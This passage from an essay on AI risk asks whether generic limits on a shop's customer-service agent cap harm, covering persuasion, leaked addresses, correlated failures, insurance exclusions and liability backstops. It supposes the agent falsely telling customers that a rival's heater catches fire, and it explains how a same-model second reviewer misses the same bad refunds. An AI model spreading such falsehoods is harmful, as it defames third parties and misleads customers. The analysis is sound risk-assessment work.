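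One of their results suggests a use for a generic limit. AI's advantage in persuasion came from how much information it could supply quickly, and coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A shop could impose that limit without knowing what its agent might argue for. But the agent would still be as persuasive as a coached expert, and it could talk to thousands of customers at once.

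Shutting down a model wouldn't end its persuasive effect on people who have already talked to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that nobody has found evidence of strong AI persuasion outside experiments. This is reassuring about large effects, since a 21-point swing would be hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence against one-point effects, which would go unnoticed without a very large trial.

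### Secrets and methods that spread

The intruder with a stolen login might be a violent former partner looking for a customer's new address. The shop can reset the password and reverse any refund, but the customer may have to move house. The harm lasts as long as the address stays correct, even if the shop shuts down the agent a minute after it reveals the address.

Knowledge can also reach people who never had access to the agent. Suppose the agent explains to one customer how to open a lock that the shop sells, and everyone who learns the method teaches it to one new person a week. After ten weeks, 1,024 people know it. The shop loses control of the method as soon as somebody learns it, just as a developer loses control of a model's weights once they are published. The limits on the agent cap how fast it gives out such information, but not how far the information spreads afterwards.

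The shop could set a ceiling of zero on address leaks by hiding addresses from the agent and letting it confirm only that a parcel is on its way. The shop can't do the same for every fact that a general-purpose model learned in training, because it doesn't know which of them are dangerous.

### Separate firms that fail together

If 500 shops use the same model and the same limits, one shared flaw could cost them $600,000 × 500 = $300 million without any shop exceeding its ceiling. No one would have set a ceiling on the total, because no one decides how many shops use the model.

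Sharing a model can make shops fail together without raising their average loss. Suppose each of the 500 shops has a 1 percent chance a year of losing $600,000. Together they lose an average of $3 million a year, whether or not their failures coincide. If they fail independently, the chance that more than 15 fail in the same year is below 1 in 10,000, so the total almost never exceeds $9 million. If they always fail together, they lose $300 million in one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest.

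This may be part of why people disagree about the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of systemic exclusion, in which every employer or lender turns away the same people. They may be right about exclusion, but a bank or hospital system that can survive ordinary losses may not survive if they all happen in the same week.

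Buying models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and isolated the part of each model's behavior that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. If this part has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between models, the variance of the average over *N* models is:

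> ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / *N*

Adding models shrinks only the second term. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and the first term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of models would cut the variance by only about half. The correlation was higher among more capable models, and whether two models came from the same developer made no significant difference.

Agreement between models isn't always harmful. In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, prices followed true values more closely when more of the traders were AI models with accurate information. When all the models read the same false commentary, pricing errors reached five to seven times those in a market of random traders. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds outside finance.

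Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, calculates how many independent decision-makers a large group of AI-advised investors amounts to:

> effective number = 1 / [(1 − *h*) × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *H*)]

Here *h* is the share of the variation in advice that comes from each client's own circumstances, *c* is the share of the rest that all developers' models have in common, and *H* measures how concentrated the market is, from near 0 for many small developers to 1 for a single one. With *h* = 0.4, *c* = 0.48 and *H* = 0.66, millions of clients amount to about 2.0 independent investors. Splitting the market among many small developers, so that *H* is near 0, would raise that only to 3.5.

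In Kohli's simulations, spreading clients across developers had almost no effect on market-wide selling, but varying the agents' selling thresholds, spreading trades over time and adding a breaker together cut the worst selling by 63 percent. The result comes from one independent researcher's model, but it fits the FARSIGHT simulation, where less synchronized agents were less likely to crash the market. A single firm gains little by staggering its own agents if other firms don't stagger theirs.

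The same problem can defeat a combination of safeguards inside one company. If the shop has a second copy of the model review refunds, and each copy independently misses 1 bad refund in 100, both miss only 1 in 10,000. But *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail on the same input, and their agreement then makes the wrong answer look reliable. In the worst case, the second copy catches none of the bad refunds that the first one misses. Tomašev and colleagues likewise argue that layers of defense are robust only if their failures are largely uncorrelated.

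A ceiling for all 500 shops would need what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, in which firms that share an environment agree on its rules. The shops could then adopt a common allowance.

### People who never used the system

Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is suing Google for at least $110 million, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Google's AI search summaries had falsely stated that a state attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company could be harmed without using the summaries itself, because its potential customers read them. A court may award much less than the company is claiming.

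The shop's agent could tell customers that a rival's heater catches fire. Limiting the agent to 2 million customers doesn't limit how many other people those customers tell. The shop could forbid the agent to discuss rivals, but that safeguard only addresses a hazard somebody has already identified.

Chin points out that discussions of AI risk often neglect second-order effects, which are harms that follow from an earlier harm. If false reports ruin the rival, its employees lose their jobs and its suppliers lose a customer. These employees and suppliers are also part of the exposed population, and nobody can list them in advance.

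### No number for the likelihood

The shop's $73 million ceiling is a worst case. None of the safeguards establishes how likely a bad episode is when nobody has identified the hazard, and even a record with no bad episodes gives only an upper limit on that probability.

Insurers have a strong financial reason to estimate such chances, but so far they mostly can't. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that generative AI failed three of the nine criteria in a standard test of whether insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, applied the test. CSIS names two of the failed criteria as the maximum possible loss and insurers' lack of information about their customers' AI. It gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another, so it's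 unclear whether insurers lack the likelihood of a loss or its typical size.

Insurers may be unable to price a risk even when losses are infrequent. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date".

### Insurance limits cap who pays

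An insurance limit caps the dollar amount the insurer pays, but it does not cap the harm. If the policy excludes a kind of loss, the insurer pays nothing for it.

Suppose a fault in the shop's agent does $10 million of harm to customers. The shop has an insurance policy with a $5 million limit and can pay $2 million itself. Its contract with the model's developer caps the developer's liability at the last 12 months of fees, which came to $300,000. CSIS reports that such caps are common, although developers usually cover copyright claims. The table excludes any lawsuits that customers bring directly against the developer.

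| Insurance for AI losses | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Shop pays | Customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy limit | $5 million | $0.3 million | $2 million | $2.7 million |
| AI losses capped at 2.5% of the limit | $0.125 million | $0.3 million | $2 million | $7.575 million |
| AI losses excluded | $0 | $0.3 million | $2 million | $7.7 million |

Each row adds up to $10 million. The 2.5 percent comes from the insurer QBE's policy extension for fines under the EU's AI Act, described in Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*.

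Insurers have been moving to exclude AI from their coverage. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators to approve AI exclusions. Berkley's wording covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its own exclusions. In January 2026, the body that drafts standard US policy forms introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites an April report that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. Approved exclusions aren't yet in every policy, and in July Insurance Journal (2026) reported that no leading court case had shown how judges would interpret the new wording.

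Some insurers are selling AI cover instead. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for businesses whose agents act on their behalf, which would suit the shop. According to CSIS, specialist AI policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Insurers worry most about failures shared by many companies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault at an AI provider that caused a thousand losses at once. Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes widespread ones. Insurance therefore tends to be missing for the harms that each firm's own limits also leave uncapped.

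Insurance can still change how much harm occurs. Fire insurers founded the US association that writes fire safety codes, and they charge less where towns enforce the codes well. An AI insurer could require separate backups or a daily limit on refunds. An insured company may also become less careful, and one that can't get insurance may decide not to use AI. These effects can make harm more or less likely, but none of them sets a maximum on it.

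### Whether law and institutions have time to react

Defenders of generic limits can reply that the remaining harms are slow, so courts, regulators and insurers will deal with them as they do with harms from other products. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, lent this view some support by describing one kind of AI risk as an "evolution of an existing risk". He was not certain that any AI risk is entirely new.

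The reply works well for covert political persuasion, if the effect is as small as Velez and colleagues found. It works fairly well for bystanders who lose money, since a company like Wolf River can sue. It works less well for customers who each lose $2 a month, because few would notice and none would find it worth suing alone. Customers would lose $96 million if a regulator stopped the shop's agent after two years, and $960 million if it took 20 years, which is roughly how long CSIS says cyber insurance took to mature. Regulators can act much faster than that, but somebody has to bring them evidence of a pattern that no single customer can see.

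Disclosure and shared failures cause harm quickly. A former partner needs to learn an address only once to find someone, and simulated trading agents crashed a market within minutes. For sudden losses on this scale, governments have mostly arranged who pays. Britain and the United States did so quickly, but only after the damage. Britain set up a terrorism insurance pool in 1993 after bombings in London, and the United States created a federal backstop in 2002 after the September 11 attacks.

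The United States acted in advance on nuclear power with a 1957 liability law, passed when insurers wouldn't cover commercial reactors on affordable terms. CSIS notes that this was manageable, with about a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, and proposes a similar but broader backstop for AI. Lawmakers would have to name some hazards to define which AI losses it covers.
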